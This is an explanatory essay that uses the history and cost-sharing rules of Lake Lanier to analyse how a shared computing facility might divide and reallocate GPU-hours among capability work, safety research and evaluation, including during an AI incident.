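The federal appeals ruling *In re MDL-1824 Tri-State Water Rights Litigation* (Eleventh Circuit, 2011) describes three layers of storage in Lake Lanier, north of Atlanta. The lowest holds 867,600 acre-feet for severe droughts. The middle layer, about 1.05 million acre-feet, serves power stations, ships and cities. The Army Corps of Engineers normally leaves the top 598,800 acre-feet empty to catch floods. That top layer is nearly a quarter of the lake's volume, and nobody may borrow it, much like a hard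 partition on a computer cluster.

The comparison fails because dams last much longer than processors. The Corps built Lake Lanier's dam between 1950 and 1957, and it still works, while Harvard's Kempner Institute expects its processors to last about five years. A ten-year lawsuit over a dam is expensive, but the winner still gets the storage. If a dispute over a cluster took that long, it would outlast two sets of processors.

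The same water can also serve more than one purpose, as when a release from Lake Lanier drives the turbines and then flows past Atlanta's water intakes. By changing the release schedule and planning a new management system, the Corps raised its estimate of what cities could take downstream from 230 million gallons a day in 1975 to 327 million in 1986, with little or no loss of power. A computing centre can make similar gains by filling idle hours, but once the machine is full, each GPU-hour can serve only one job.

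### Separable costs and remaining benefits

A dam's planners have to decide how much of it each purpose should pay for. US agencies agreed on a preferred method in March 1954, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2016) recounts in training slides. The method, called separable costs–remaining benefits, has four steps:

1. Estimate what the whole project costs and what it would cost without each purpose. The difference is that purpose's separable cost, which it pays itself.
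2. Subtract all the separable costs from the total. What remains is the joint cost.
3. Take each purpose's benefit, or the cost of a separate project for it if that is lower, since no sensible user would pay more than either. Subtract the separable cost to get the remaining benefit.
4. Divide the joint cost in proportion to the remaining benefits.

Suppose a computing facility for capability work, safety research and evaluation costs $100 million a year (all figures here are invented). It would cost $50 million without capability work, $85 million without safety research and $88 million without evaluation. The benefits are $80 million from capability work, $40 million from safety research and $30 million from evaluation. A separate facility for each purpose would cost as much as that purpose's benefit.

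| $ million a year | Capability work | Safety research | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable cost | 50 | 15 | 12 | 77 |
| Benefit | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| Remaining benefit | 30 | 25 | 18 | 73 |
| Part of the joint cost | 9.45 | 7.88 | 5.67 | 23 |
| Cost share | 59.45 | 22.88 | 17.67 | 100 |

Safety research, for example, pays

15 + 23 × 25 ÷ 73 = 22.88

The cost shares are therefore about 59, 23 and 18 per cent. They determine how the initial costs are divided, but not how payments or machine time are divided when needs change.

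No purpose pays more than it would for a facility of its own. Two of them might still do better by leaving together, so the planners have to check each pair:

- Capability work and safety research pay $82.3 million. A facility for those two would cost $88 million.
- Capability work and evaluation pay $77.1 million, against $85 million.
- Safety research and evaluation pay $40.5 million, against $50 million.

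With three purposes, every pair passes this test if the separable costs add up to no more than the total cost, as they do here. Each purpose then pays at least its separable cost, so the other two together pay no more than a facility built without that purpose would cost. If the separable costs add up to more than the total, no division of the cost can satisfy every pair.

With more parties, the method can fail to satisfy every group even when another division would. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, applied it to six groups of Swedish municipalities that could share a water system. Three neighbouring groups would together have paid 29.80 million kronor, although they could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million. A computing facility with three purposes but ten funders could have the same problem.

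The benefits are the hardest figures to estimate, especially for safety research, and each party has a reason to understate its own. But the method limits the effect of a wrong estimate. If the planners valued safety research at $20 million instead of $40 million, its share of the cost would fall from $22.9 million to $17.2 million, and that share could never fall below the separable cost of $15 million. If they valued it at $400 million, its share would not change, because the method counts benefits only up to the cost of a separate facility, which is $40 million. If the benefit were below $15 million, the facility should not serve safety research.

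### The Shapley value and the nucleolus

Game theorists have proposed other ways to divide a joint cost. The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, starts by imagining that the purposes join one at a time and that each pays whatever its arrival adds. It then averages the results over every possible order. In the example, safety research would pay $40 million if it came first. If it came second, it would pay $8 million after capability work or $20 million after evaluation. If it came last, it would pay $15 million. There are six orders, and its average is

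(40 + 40 + 8 + 20 + 15 + 15) ÷ 6 = 23

The Shapley value guarantees that nobody's bill falls when the total cost rises, but a group may still be better off leaving. In the Swedish case, the Shapley charges for the same three neighbours totalled 430,000 kronor more than they would have paid as a separate group.

The nucleolus divides costs so that the smallest saving any group of partners gets by staying is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If any division gives no group a reason to leave, the nucleolus is one such division. Its weakness is that a partner's bill can fall when the total cost rises. A variant, the proportional nucleolus, avoids this by comparing what each group saves with what it could have saved on its own. Young and colleagues thought the variant deserved serious consideration.

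In the example, the four methods give similar cost shares but divide an overrun quite differently. The last column assumes that the facility costs $4 million more than expected while the cost of every alternative stays the same.

| Method | Capability, safety and evaluation pay ($ million) | How they split a $4 million overrun ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 59.5, 22.9, 17.7 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 |
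| Shapley value | 60.5, 23.0, 16.5 | 1.3 each |
| Nucleolus | 57.7, 22.7, 19.7 | 1.3 each |
| Proportional nucleolus | 56.0, 22.5, 21.6 | 1.9, 1.4, 0.7 |

Under the Corps's preferred method, evaluation has the smallest cost share but pays 44 per cent of the overrun. The facility without evaluation would still cost $88 million, so the whole $4 million overrun is added to evaluation's separable cost. It is also added in full to the separable cost of each of the other two purposes, which reduces the joint cost from $23 million to $15 million. This reduction helps capability work most because it was paying the largest part of the joint cost. In the Swedish case, an overrun of 4 million kronor cut one group's bill by 160,000. Young and colleagues concluded that from a normative standpoint the method "may be one of the worst". Partners who use it would do well to agree separately on how to share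 overruns.

With three purposes, all these methods need the same seven cost estimates. With six, the Corps's method needs 13, while the Shapley value and the nucleolus need 63. The Swedish municipalities avoided the need for these estimates by dividing costs according to population. A computing centre could similarly charge by GPU-hours used, which is simple and hard to dispute. But if capability work used 85 per cent of the hours in the example, its share would be $85 million, which is $5 million more than the cost of a separate facility.

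### Who can approve a change

Congress has specifically authorised 91 Corps facilities to supply water to cities and industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Using Army Corps of Engineers Reservoirs for Municipal and Industrial Water Supply*. The Water Supply Act of 1958 (part of *Public Law 85-500*) also lets the Corps add water-supply storage to other reservoirs if the users pay for it. The Corps must get Congress's approval for changes that "would seriously affect the purposes" of a reservoir or involve "major structural or operational changes". The Act sets no percentage for either test. The CREATE AI Act's "significant percentage" for safety would have been equally vague, though it was meant to guarantee a share rather than limit an agency.

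Below that threshold, officials approve changes under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance of Delegation of Approval and Execution Authority* (2024). The Corps's Director of Civil Works can approve a reallocation that meets these conditions:

- It involves less than 50,000 acre-feet or 20 per cent of total storage, counted cumulatively.
- It does not seriously affect any authorised purpose or require a major structural or operational change.
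- It leaves the space reserved for floods unchanged.

The Corps must first notify the office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Civil Works. If that office raises no issue within 30 days of acknowledging the notice, the Corps may go ahead. The Assistant Secretary handles larger changes, unless they need approval from Congress.

Because the limit is cumulative, the Corps can't divide a large reallocation into several small ones to stay under it. The memorandum does not state whether a change must satisfy both size limits or only one. At Lake Lanier, 50,000 acre-feet is less than 5 per cent of the storage in the middle layer, while 20 per cent of that layer is about 210,000 acre-feet. An older rule was clearer because it set the limit at 15 per cent or 50,000 acre-feet, whichever was less.

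These powers can also expire. The Army withdrew an earlier delegation in 2018, then granted a new one for three years in April 2020. It reissued the 2020 delegation in September 2023, citing drought, so the Corps seems to have been without it for five months.

### What a new user pays

A city that takes over storage must pay for it, even if the government finished the dam long ago. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1*, an older policy pamphlet, lets the city repay the cost over 30 years with interest. If the change requires new construction, the city pays for that while the work is under way. The pamphlet also requires the city to pay its share of yearly operation and maintenance and of any repairs or replacements.

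The pamphlet has separate rules for irrigators who temporarily use storage meant for a city. Their agreements last at most five years but can be extended, and they pay all the running costs of the space they use. When the city takes over the storage, it gets no credit for their payments, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. A computing centre could use similar terms for companies that borrow time reserved for safety research.

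The 30-year term would not suit processors. Suppose a new user takes over 10 per cent of a cluster that has just cost $100 million, and pays 5 per cent interest:

- Over 30 years, it would pay about $650,000 a year, mostly for processors that no longer exist.
- Over 5 years, it would pay about $2.3 million a year, and finish paying when the processors wear out.

If a new user joined after three years, a fair price would be closer to $4 million than $10 million, because only two of the five years would be left. The operator would also have to decide whether the new user must contribute to the next set of processors. Replacing processors may be a cluster's largest cost, whereas replacement is only an occasional expense for a dam.

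### Lake Lanier before the lawsuits

By the time Congress authorised Lake Lanier's dam in 1946, engineers had put a money value on its benefits for power, navigation and flood control, but not for city water, probably because Atlanta did not need more yet. The federal agency that sells the dam's power paid about $30 million of the $47 million construction cost, and Atlanta paid nothing. In 1951 Gerald Ford, then a congressman, asked an Army Corps of Engineers officer whether Atlanta might one day want more water. The officer replied that a major diversion would need new authority.

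The founders of a computing facility could easily make the same omission. If they expect little demand for evaluation, they may assign it no share of the costs, and evaluators who arrive later will have no clear right to machine time.

Towns around the lake began signing temporary contracts for its water in 1973. In 1989 a draft Corps report recommended permanently allocating 207,000 acre-feet to water supply for an estimated $49.4 million, slightly more than the whole dam had cost, before adjusting for inflation. The temporary contracts expired in January 1990, but the Corps let the towns keep taking water on roughly the same terms. Alabama, which is downstream, feared losing water and sued that June.

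Alabama, Florida and Georgia then negotiated for more than a decade. Under a 1992 agreement, users could continue to take water, with reasonable increases, but gained no permanent right to it. In 1997 the states and Congress approved a compact to find a formula for dividing the water. The states had not agreed on a formula when the compact expired in August 2003.

### Two courts and two readings of the law

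In January 2003 Georgia, its water suppliers, the Corps and the dam's power customers agreed to settle a separate lawsuit. Water supply would get up to 240,858 acre-feet, about 22 per cent of the storage, for ten years, renewable once. Water users would pay more, and the power customers would receive the money as a credit on their bills. Alabama and Florida objected. In the D.C. Circuit's *Southeastern Federal Power Customers, Inc. v. Geren* (2008), a federal appeals court in Washington sided with them and rejected each of the main defences of the deal:

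- **The towns were already taking much of the water.** The court compared the deal with the amount of storage set aside for water supply when the lake opened, which was zero. Even the increase over 2002, about 9 per cent of the storage, was significant.
- **Georgia had earlier asked for 35 per cent.** The court saw no rational reason why 35 per cent would be a major change and 22 per cent would not.
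- **The power customers would receive compensation.** Less water would still flow downstream.
- **The deal was temporary.** If temporary changes didn't count, the Corps could avoid Congress indefinitely by renewing them.

One judge agreed with the result but not with the baseline of zero, which implied that Atlanta's suppliers had been taking water illegally for years. Computing centres that lend out idle time could face a similar argument. Suppose safety researchers are entitled to 10 per cent of a cluster but use only 4 per cent for five years, while other users take the rest. If the researchers then ask for the other 6 per cent, they are claiming only what they are entitled to, but the other users will see it as a cut. The rules should state that using borrowed time creates no right to keep it.

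In 2009 a federal district court in Florida went further and ordered the Corps to cut the water supply drastically after three years unless the states settled or Congress acted. The Eleventh Circuit overturned that order in 2011. It held that water supply had been an authorised purpose from the start, because the 1946 law had adopted a report in which engineers wrote that the minimum release for Atlanta "may have to be increased somewhat as the area develops". It also held that the Corps could expand the water supply to some extent even if this reduced power generation. This authority was in addition to the Corps's powers under the Water Supply Act of 1958. The D.C. Circuit had not considered the 1946 law, because the parties before it relied only on the 1958 Act.

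The Eleventh Circuit also left open how to measure the size of a change. The Corps estimated that existing withdrawals needed 11.7 per cent of the storage but reduced hydropower across the river system by only 1 per cent. A rule based on storage could block that change, while a rule based on harm to hydropower would probably allow it. Similarly, taking 10 per cent of a cluster's GPU-hours might barely affect other users if the hours were idle, or might make them miss a deadline.

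### The outcome since 2011

The court gave the Corps one year to determine its authority. The Corps decided in 2017 that Lake Lanier could provide up to 254,170 acre-feet for water supply, according to the storage agreement published by the Georgia Environmental Protection Division (2020). It signed that agreement with Georgia on 20 January 2021, according to the Atlanta Regional Commission. The Georgia Attorney General's Office (2021) said the agreement would support withdrawals of 222 million gallons a day. Georgia got about 24 per cent of the lake's storage, based on the storage figure in the 2003 settlement, which is slightly more than the share the D.C. Circuit had found unlawful without Congress's approval.

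Later in 2021, a district court upheld the Corps's new operating plan, writing that "Decades of deferral and delay due to litigation should end" (quoted by the Atlanta Regional Commission). Alabama and several environmental groups appealed. In December 2023, Alabama, Georgia and the Corps announced an agreement to guarantee minimum river flows during droughts. The Georgia Governor's Office (2023) expected the agreement to end Alabama's lawsuit.

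The appeals court dismissed Alabama's case in February 2026, according to E&E News' *With Alabama case dismissed, tristate water wars are officially over*. The environmental groups' appeal was still pending then, as Hoodline's *Atlanta Gets Breather in Water Wars as Alabama Walks Away From ACF* (2026) also reports.

### How long it took, and who received compensation

The permanent reallocation took more than 31 years from the Corps's draft report to the signed contract. Georgia formally asked for more water in 2000 and waited over 20 years. If a cluster's hardware lasts five years, its operator would replace it six times in 31 years.

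Congressional approval can be quick. In 1955 the Corps supported a request from Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, for 10 million gallons of water a day, and Congress authorised it the following year. The request was small, and the Corps expected no material harm to power generation or to users downstream. The later requests were larger and had organised opponents.

The Corps let the towns keep using the water during the dispute, after their contracts had expired. With no new contracts, it froze the price of water at its 1980s level, which hurt the power customers. They sued in 2000, arguing that the frozen price made their electricity rates unfairly high. In computing, a frozen price would probably hurt the new user instead, since newer chips usually do the same work for less money.

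Payment satisfied the power customers in 2003, but the settlement still failed because Alabama and Florida were worried about the river rather than the price of electricity. The Eleventh Circuit later told the Corps to consider whether compensation affects how large a change it may make, but did not decide the question itself. Alabama eventually accepted a guaranteed minimum flow, which is similar to a guaranteed minimum of machine time at a computing facility. Displaced researchers might also prefer such a guarantee to cash, particularly if they couldn't buy suitable time elsewhere.

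Some users lost rights they thought they had. In 1974 Gwinnett County obtained an option to buy permanent storage when its temporary contract ended, partly so that it could sell bonds to pay for its waterworks. The contract ended in 1990, and the county had not shown that it ever exercised the option. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2011 that the option had lapsed, because the contract set no deadline and the county therefore had to act within a reasonable time. The towns of Gainesville and Buford kept their right to take a combined 10 million gallons a day, which the Corps had granted as compensation for the lake flooding their water intakes in the 1950s. Theirs were the only water allocations left when all the temporary contracts expired in 1990.

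## Ways to write rules that can change, compared on one example

Georgia waited more than 20 years for a larger share of Lake Lanier, largely because the law protected people who already depended on the water. A fixed share of a computing facility works in much the same way. If safety researchers hold 23 per cent of the machine time, a capability team with more money and a tighter deadline can't take it, but the researchers also can't get more when they need it. A rule that makes their share easy to increase usually makes it easy to cut as well.

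Drafters can reduce this trade-off with reserves, pre-emption or the sale of unused time. These tools differ in how many hours they can reallocate and who is likely to misuse them.

### The theory of rigid and flexible contracts

No contract can cover every future event, so economists study what happens when partners leave gaps. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) summarise the older answer before offering their own. In the older account, the partners renegotiate once they know more and reach an efficient result, but each prepares too little beforehand because it expects to share the benefit of its preparations with the other.

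Suppose safety researchers could spend $4 million adapting their software to a shared machine and gain research worth $6 million. If they expect to lose half of that gain in a later renegotiation, they would be spending $4 million to get $3 million, so they won't begin. Promising them a share that nobody can reopen removes this worry, but only if the operator could not profit from breaking the promise later.

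Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, study a project owner who learns what it costs her to continue a contract only after the other party has done its work. The right to end the contract gives her flexibility but weakens the other party's incentives. A facility's operator is in a similar position if a better-paying customer appears after the safety team has hired its staff.

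Hart and Moore base their own argument for rigid contracts on resentment. A court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit, so a partner who feels short-changed may keep to the letter and withhold everything else. Hart and Moore call this shading. At a computing centre, a capability team that has lost machine time might stop giving help that no contract required, such as lending its engineers to the evaluators.

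In their model, the contract determines what people feel entitled to. If it allows only one outcome, nobody feels cheated by that outcome. If it allows several, each party feels entitled to the best one for itself. Applied to a capability team and a group of evaluators, the capability team's final payoff is

U = u − θ × a

where u is the value of the hours it receives and a is the evaluators' grievance, the gap between the best outcome the contract allowed them and the one they got. The number θ, above 0 and at most 1, measures how much of that grievance they pass on through shading. The evaluators' payoff has the same form, with the roles reversed.

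Suppose a board may move up to 4 million GPU-hours from capability work to evaluation, and that an hour is worth $5 to the evaluators and $2.50 to the capability team. With θ at 0.25:

- If the board moves 2 million hours, the gain is $5 million. The evaluators feel short-changed by $10 million and the capability team by $5 million, so shading costs $3.75 million and leaves a net gain of $1.25 million.
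- If it moves all 4 million, the gain is $10 million. Only the capability team has a grievance, also of $10 million, so shading costs $2.5 million and the net gain is $7.5 million.

The compromise does worse because it annoys both sides. If θ were 0.5, the two sides together would be $2.5 million worse off than under a contract that allowed no transfers.

Hart and Moore admit that no single experiment supported their exact assumptions when they wrote, but later laboratory experiments found more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. The model also assumes that the parties negotiated under fairly competitive conditions. Safety researchers with only one facility to choose from might resent their share from the first day, however clearly the contract stated it.

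The most useful result for drafters is that parties should restrict the terms they fight over most, such as price, and leave more freedom where their interests conflict less. An ordinary employment contract does this by setting the wage and letting the employer choose the task. For a shared facility, that suggests fixing the number of hours that can be reallocated and the compensation for them, while letting the evaluators choose their own tests.

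### An incident and a shortage

The example is a facility that supplies 40 million GPU-hours a year at $2.50 each, or $100 million in total. That is about 4,600 chips running continuously, which is close to the size of the whole NAIRR pilot. Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the pilot is equivalent to 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The partners split both the cost and the GPU-hours according to the shares from the reservoir method, which are 59 per cent for capability work, 23 per cent for safety research and 18 per cent for evaluation. In half a year, they may use 11.8 million hours for capability work, 4.6 million for safety research and 3.6 million for evaluation.

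Then an AI model causes a serious incident, and the evaluators need 10 million hours within six months. The other two groups want all of their time. Under fixed shares, evaluation falls short by

10 − 3.6 = 6.4 million hours

Letting groups borrow idle time changes nothing, because no time is idle. The table compares these rules with four others, in millions of GPU-hours.

| Rule | Evaluation gets | Shortfall | Others lose | Compensation |
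|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0 | None |
| Borrowing idle time | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0 | None |
| Reserve of 10%, taken from all | 5.24 | 4.76 | 1.64 | None |
| Pre-emption of 30% of the capability share | 7.14 | 2.86 | 3.54 | $8.85 million |
| Reserve and pre-emption | 8.43 | 1.57 | 4.83 | $7.97 million |
| Low floors, with the rest awarded by a committee | Up to 9.0 | At least 1.0 | Up to 5.4 | None |

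The reserve holds 2 million hours, but evaluation gains only 1.64 million because the other 0.36 million came from its own share. When the partners combine the two tools, the reserve has already reduced the capability share to 10.62 million hours, so 30 per cent of that share is 3.19 million. Compensation is at cost, $2.50 an hour.

The last row assumes guaranteed minimums, or floors, of 40, 15 and 12 per cent. Floors must total less than 100 per cent, or they would be fixed shares. These leave 6.6 million hours each half-year for a committee to award. Evaluation could receive all of those hours or none, and with none it would have 2.4 million hours, a third less than under fixed shares. Low floors can move the most time in the example because they guarantee each group the least.

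### When safety research has time to spare

Now suppose there is no incident, safety research uses only 2 million hours, and capability work wants 15 million. Evaluation uses its normal 3.6 million. Under fixed shares, 2.6 million hours, worth $6.5 million at cost, go unused while the capability team is 3.2 million short. If the team may borrow the unused hours, it gets 14.4 million and is 0.6 million short.

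Keeping the reserve empty would add to the waste, bringing the idle total, with safety's unused time, to 4.14 million hours, a fifth of the machine's time. If such an incident affected one half-year in ten, the operator would leave the reserve's 2 million hours idle in nine half-years for each one in which it used them. The partners can avoid most of that waste by lending the reserve to short jobs that will finish or stop when an emergency begins.

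The two cases can also coincide. If an incident occurs while safety research is using only 2 million hours, evaluation could receive

- 3.24 million from its own share
- 2.14 million that safety research isn't using
- 2 million from the reserve
- 2.62 million by pre-emption

for a total of 10 million. The capability team would lose 0.57 million fewer hours to pre-emption than the 30 per cent rule allows. The rules should therefore say which source comes first. Without such an order, an operator might interrupt the capability team while safety's processors stood idle, or let the capability team borrow them first.

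### Borrowing

The scheduler lends idle processors automatically, so borrowing needs no official trigger or proof of need. Borrowing ends once the owner submits work and the running jobs finish, which happens sooner if the operator limits job length, as the Center for AI Safety does.

To audit the loan, the operator has to record both who used each hour and whose entitlement it came from. An ordinary usage report would show that capability work took 14.4 million hours in the quiet half-year, but not that 2.6 million of them came from safety research's entitlement. Without the second figure, a later board could mistake the borrowed hours for part of the capability team's normal share.

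Lenders and operators can abuse borrowing too. A safety team that fears losing its share may run pointless jobs to look busy. An operator who would rather serve the capability team might make the safety team's access slow and awkward, then point to its low use. A reviewer couldn't detect either abuse from the log alone, and would have to ask the researchers what they ran and what stopped them from running more.

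### Reserves

A facility can add a reserve on top of existing shares instead of taking it from them. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the National Science and Technology Council's blueprint for an emergency computing reserve after COVID-19, estimates that US agencies would need 20 per cent extra capacity in normal times. In the example, that means 8 million more hours a year for $20 million. During the incident, evaluation would get 7.6 million hours in the half-year without reducing anyone else's hours.

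The agencies intended a computing centre to use the extra machines for its own work in normal times and, in return, commit a much larger part of its whole system in an emergency. If the $20 million bought a claim on 40 per cent of the enlarged machine, the evaluators would get 9.6 million hours in half a year, nearly all they need. The other users would then have to make room after all, but they would have had extra capacity in normal times.

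Under the National Science and Technology Council's plan for the reserve, a programme office would write activation and deactivation criteria in advance and start the process when a crisis met them. A separate federal body would approve activation and the rules for allocating time. The office could also request activation in a crisis that met none of the criteria, which is sensible because nobody can list every danger from a new AI model beforehand.

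*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a one-day discussion in August 2024 in which 20 experts, mostly from government, tried out the design on two hypothetical crises, a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They did not settle how large a crisis should be to activate the reserve. More than a dozen federally managed emergencies were in effect at the time, too many to activate it for all of them, but limiting it to events as large as COVID-19 seemed too strict.

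They also found that legal authority could take longer to arrange than the technology. An agency might need months to get permission to share its computers, even in a crisis. Without agreements signed in advance, an evaluation reserve could therefore have 2 million hours ready that nobody was allowed to use. The national reserve had a pilot office by then, but the latest activity listed by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

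The example facility could require only modest proof from the evaluators, who would name the model and the suspected danger, estimate the hours needed, and show that their own share won't cover the work. An official from outside both the evaluation and capability teams could then release the reserve in blocks of, say, 500,000 hours, adding a new block once the evaluators had used most of the last. Access would end when they stopped needing new blocks or reached the limit. Releasing the reserve in blocks would also reduce the damage if the evaluators exaggerated their needs.

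An annual exercise is the best way to audit a reserve. The US blueprint calls for at least one a year, and the facility could use it to measure how long operators take to clear the reserved processors. The most likely abuse is that managers gradually turn the reserve into ordinary supply by opening it for urgent projects that aren't quite emergencies. Publishing each release and the reason for it would make this easier to notice.

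### Pre-emption

The pre-emption rule reallocates more computing time than the 10 per cent reserve and leaves no processors idle, but it interrupts people who were counting on their allocations. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that the 2020 effort against COVID-19 had delayed other science and could harm competitiveness in the long term.

The clearest existing trigger is the emergency clause in Article 17(9) of the EU law that founded EuroHPC (published on EUR-Lex). The Union both makes the request and decides whether the work is essential. The law sets no separate standard of proof or maximum number of hours, though the access policy could add limits. The process is fast but depends heavily on the Union's restraint.

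A private partner would probably want more protection before it agreed to give up 30 per cent of its time. The rule could require the evaluators to show that idle time and the reserve were already in use, and could give a named official with no stake in either team two or three days to decide. The capability team could appeal, but the transfer would go ahead in the meantime so that a long appeal could not block it.

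The cap needs a period as well as a percentage. Thirty per cent of the capability share for the whole half-year is 3.54 million hours. If the power expires after 60 days, it yields only

3.54 × 60 ÷ 182 = 1.17 million hours

A drafter who added a 60-day limit to reassure the capability team would cut the benefit by two-thirds, perhaps without noticing. If the rule instead allowed the full 3.54 million hours within those 60 days, the operator would have to take 91 per cent of the team's time over that period.

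Compensation at cost may also be too low. If the lost hours were worth $4 each to the capability team, a payment of $8.85 million would leave it $5.31 million worse off. Paying the team's own estimate would give it a reason to exaggerate, so agreeing on a price in advance is better, as Hart and Moore's model suggests.

The evaluators could repay in hours instead of money. Returning 3.54 million hours in the next half-year would use 98 per cent of their entitlement and almost close their programme. If they repaid over two years, they would give up about a quarter of their entitlement during that period, which would be difficult but possible.

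Evaluators could abuse pre-emption by calling routine tests emergencies, especially if someone else pays the compensation. One remedy is to make them pay part of it, perhaps a fifth, which is $1.77 million in this case. An auditor should also compare the hours they took with the hours they used and the tests they completed. If the results are too dangerous to publish, the auditor will need permission to see them in private.

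### Buying time from the other partners

Evaluators who are still 1.57 million hours short after using the reserve and pre-emption could try to buy the rest. At $4 an hour, $1.50 above cost, they would pay $6.3 million. Adding the compensation would bring the total cost of the emergency to $14.3 million, compared with $25.6 million if they bought all 6.4 million missing hours. Their normal half-year bill is $9 million, so they would probably need outside money either way.

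When hours are sold, no official has to declare an emergency, and the buyer only has to show that it can pay. The sale ends when the buyer has used the hours. Since both sides agree to the sale, nobody has much reason for shading (holding back effort or cooperation out of resentment).

The weakness of buying is that there may be only one real seller. Evaluation is short 6.4 million hours and safety research holds only 4.6 million, so most of the hours have to come from the capability team. That team could ask $10 an hour, for a total of $64 million, which is more than three years of evaluation's cost share. It could also refuse to sell, particularly if the evaluators planned to test its model. The partners could prevent both by agreeing beforehand on a maximum price and a minimum quantity that the capability team must sell, although that begins to resemble pre-emption.

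Trading is more attractive in the quiet half-year. If the safety researchers sold their 2.6 million spare hours at $2 each, they would earn $5.2 million, enough to employ 13 researchers for a year at $400,000 each (an invented figure). Under a simple borrowing rule they would get nothing for those hours, so they would have little reason to announce them early.

But a safety team could also sell hours that it ought to use, and a funder's money for safety research would then have paid for capability training. The agreement could limit sales to half of the team's share in any half-year, ban permanent sales and require the team to spend the income on safety. EuroHPC avoids the problem because it must spend the fees from commercial users on its own operating costs, so no group of researchers earns money by giving up its place. An auditor would need a register of every sale, showing the buyer,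 the price and what the buyer used the time for.

### Who can outvote whom

A board can make changes that the original rules didn't provide for, but the voting threshold may protect the weaker partners less than it appears to. Suppose votes in the example follow the cost shares of 59, 23 and 18 per cent.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a change | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Capability work alone | Capability work |
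| 75% | Capability work with either partner | Capability work |
| 80% | Capability work with safety research | Capability work or safety research |
| 85% | All three together | Any partner |

Even a 75 per cent threshold would let the capability and evaluation teams together take time from safety research. An 80 per cent threshold protects safety research but not evaluation. Only near-unanimity protects everyone, but it also lets the capability team block any transfer during an incident.

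EuroHPC uses different majorities for different decisions. For access to its supercomputers, the founding law required the Union's vote plus at least half of the votes of the Participating States, each with an equal vote. Decisions to buy, sell or retire a machine require 75 per cent of all votes. The Union holds half of those, and the states' votes are weighted by what they have paid. For gigafactories, the Council of the European Union chose the more demanding population-based majority for access conditions. In the equal vote and the 75 per cent vote, absent states count in the total, so absence has the same effect as voting no.

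A consent rule would suit the example better than a higher threshold. The board could increase anyone's share by an ordinary majority, but it could permanently reduce a share only if its holder agreed. The founding law gives each state a comparable veto over money, rather than machine time, by letting it block uses of its own contributions for applicants based in its territory. Temporary reductions would not need consent, because a veto over them would defeat the purpose of a reserve or pre-emption.

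### End dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so it favours whoever gains when the rule lapses. If the pre-emption power expires after six months, the capability team gets its time back automatically, and the evaluators have to make their case again. The same limit on the floor for safety research would force the safety researchers to argue for its renewal twice a year against larger partners. Short end dates therefore suit emergency powers much better than guaranteed minimums.

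The experts in the tabletop exercise wanted emergency projects to know from the outset that their time was limited, and most favoured a gradual return to normal because a crisis may have no clear end. However, a gradual return would reduce the hours evaluators receive by pre-emption from 3.54 million to 2.36 million if the operator took 30 per cent of the capability share for the first three months, 20 per cent in the fourth, 10 per cent in the fifth and nothing in the sixth.

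EuroHPC as a whole ends in stages. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021) sets its end date at 31 December 2033, while a consolidated text (European Union, 2021) allows the last calls for proposals or tenders, in justified cases, until 31 December 2028. That leaves five years, about the working life of a set of processors, to complete what it has started.

Scheduled reviews are milder because the old rule continues unless the reviewers change it. EuroHPC's founding law required the European Commission to complete an interim evaluation within four years of the start of Horizon Europe. The Commission may then reduce, suspend or end the Union's funding. This power gives the review force, but cutting funding is a clumsy way to correct a bad division of machine time. A first review after four years would also come too late for a cluster that lasts five years.

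The law's timetable for audits is closer to what a cluster needs. Each host must have a certified audit procedure that covers operating costs and users' access time, and must report to the Governing Board by 31 January each year. But the board might not learn of misuse that occurs in early January until nearly 13 months later. For a half-year emergency, the example facility would need monthly figures.

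If the board reconsiders every share every six months, safety researchers can't count on their 23 per cent for longer than that, and they may again hesitate to spend $4 million on software. To avoid this, the board could check usage figures twice a year but reconsider the shares only if the figures cross an agreed threshold.

### When use changes for good

One emergency is no reason to recalculate what everyone pays, because if evaluation covers the compensation itself, at average cost, its share of the cost already matches its use. If it uses 7.14 million hours in the incident half-year and 3.6 million in the other, it has used 10.74 million of the year's 40 million hours, or 26.9 per cent. It has paid its normal $18 million plus $8.85 million in compensation, for a total of $26.85 million, which is also 26.9 per cent of the year's cost.

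The partners could agree on a test for lasting changes. For example, they could reopen the cost shares when a purpose's average use over two years differs from its share by more than 5 percentage points. One such incident in two years would raise evaluation's average to 22.4 per cent, and the shares would stay the same. Two would raise it to 26.9 per cent, and the partners would have to negotiate.

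The same test could hurt safety research. If it used only 2 million hours every half-year, its average would be 10 per cent, 13 percentage points below its share. Its partners could then demand a permanent cut, even if its use was low because it lacked engineers rather than research ideas. A careful drafter would let a purpose with low use keep its entitlement as long as it keeps paying, or give up part of its entitlement and payments with a right to return after, say, six months' notice.

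The partners must also decide which costs to reopen. They have already bought the processors, so they might leave the capital cost alone and adjust only the operating cost. Suppose operations account for $40 million of the yearly $100 million, and evaluation's use settles at 27 per cent:

- If nothing changes, evaluation pays $18 million a year.
- If only the operating cost follows use, it pays $10.8 million for capital and $10.8 million for operations, or $21.6 million.
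- If all costs follow use, it pays $27 million.

The middle option still gives the evaluation team more hours than its capital contribution paid for, so the capability team may object. The partners could settle the difference when they replace the hardware, since they have to raise new capital then anyway.

They can also change the balance earlier by adding processors. The 2021 version of EuroHPC's founding law gave the Union part of any extra time from an upgrade, in proportion to its contribution. If evaluation's funders bought another 4 million GPU-hours a year for the example facility and received all of them, evaluation would have 11.2 million of 44 million hours, or 25 per cent. Capability work would keep its 23.6 million hours, but its share would fall from 59 to about 54 per cent.
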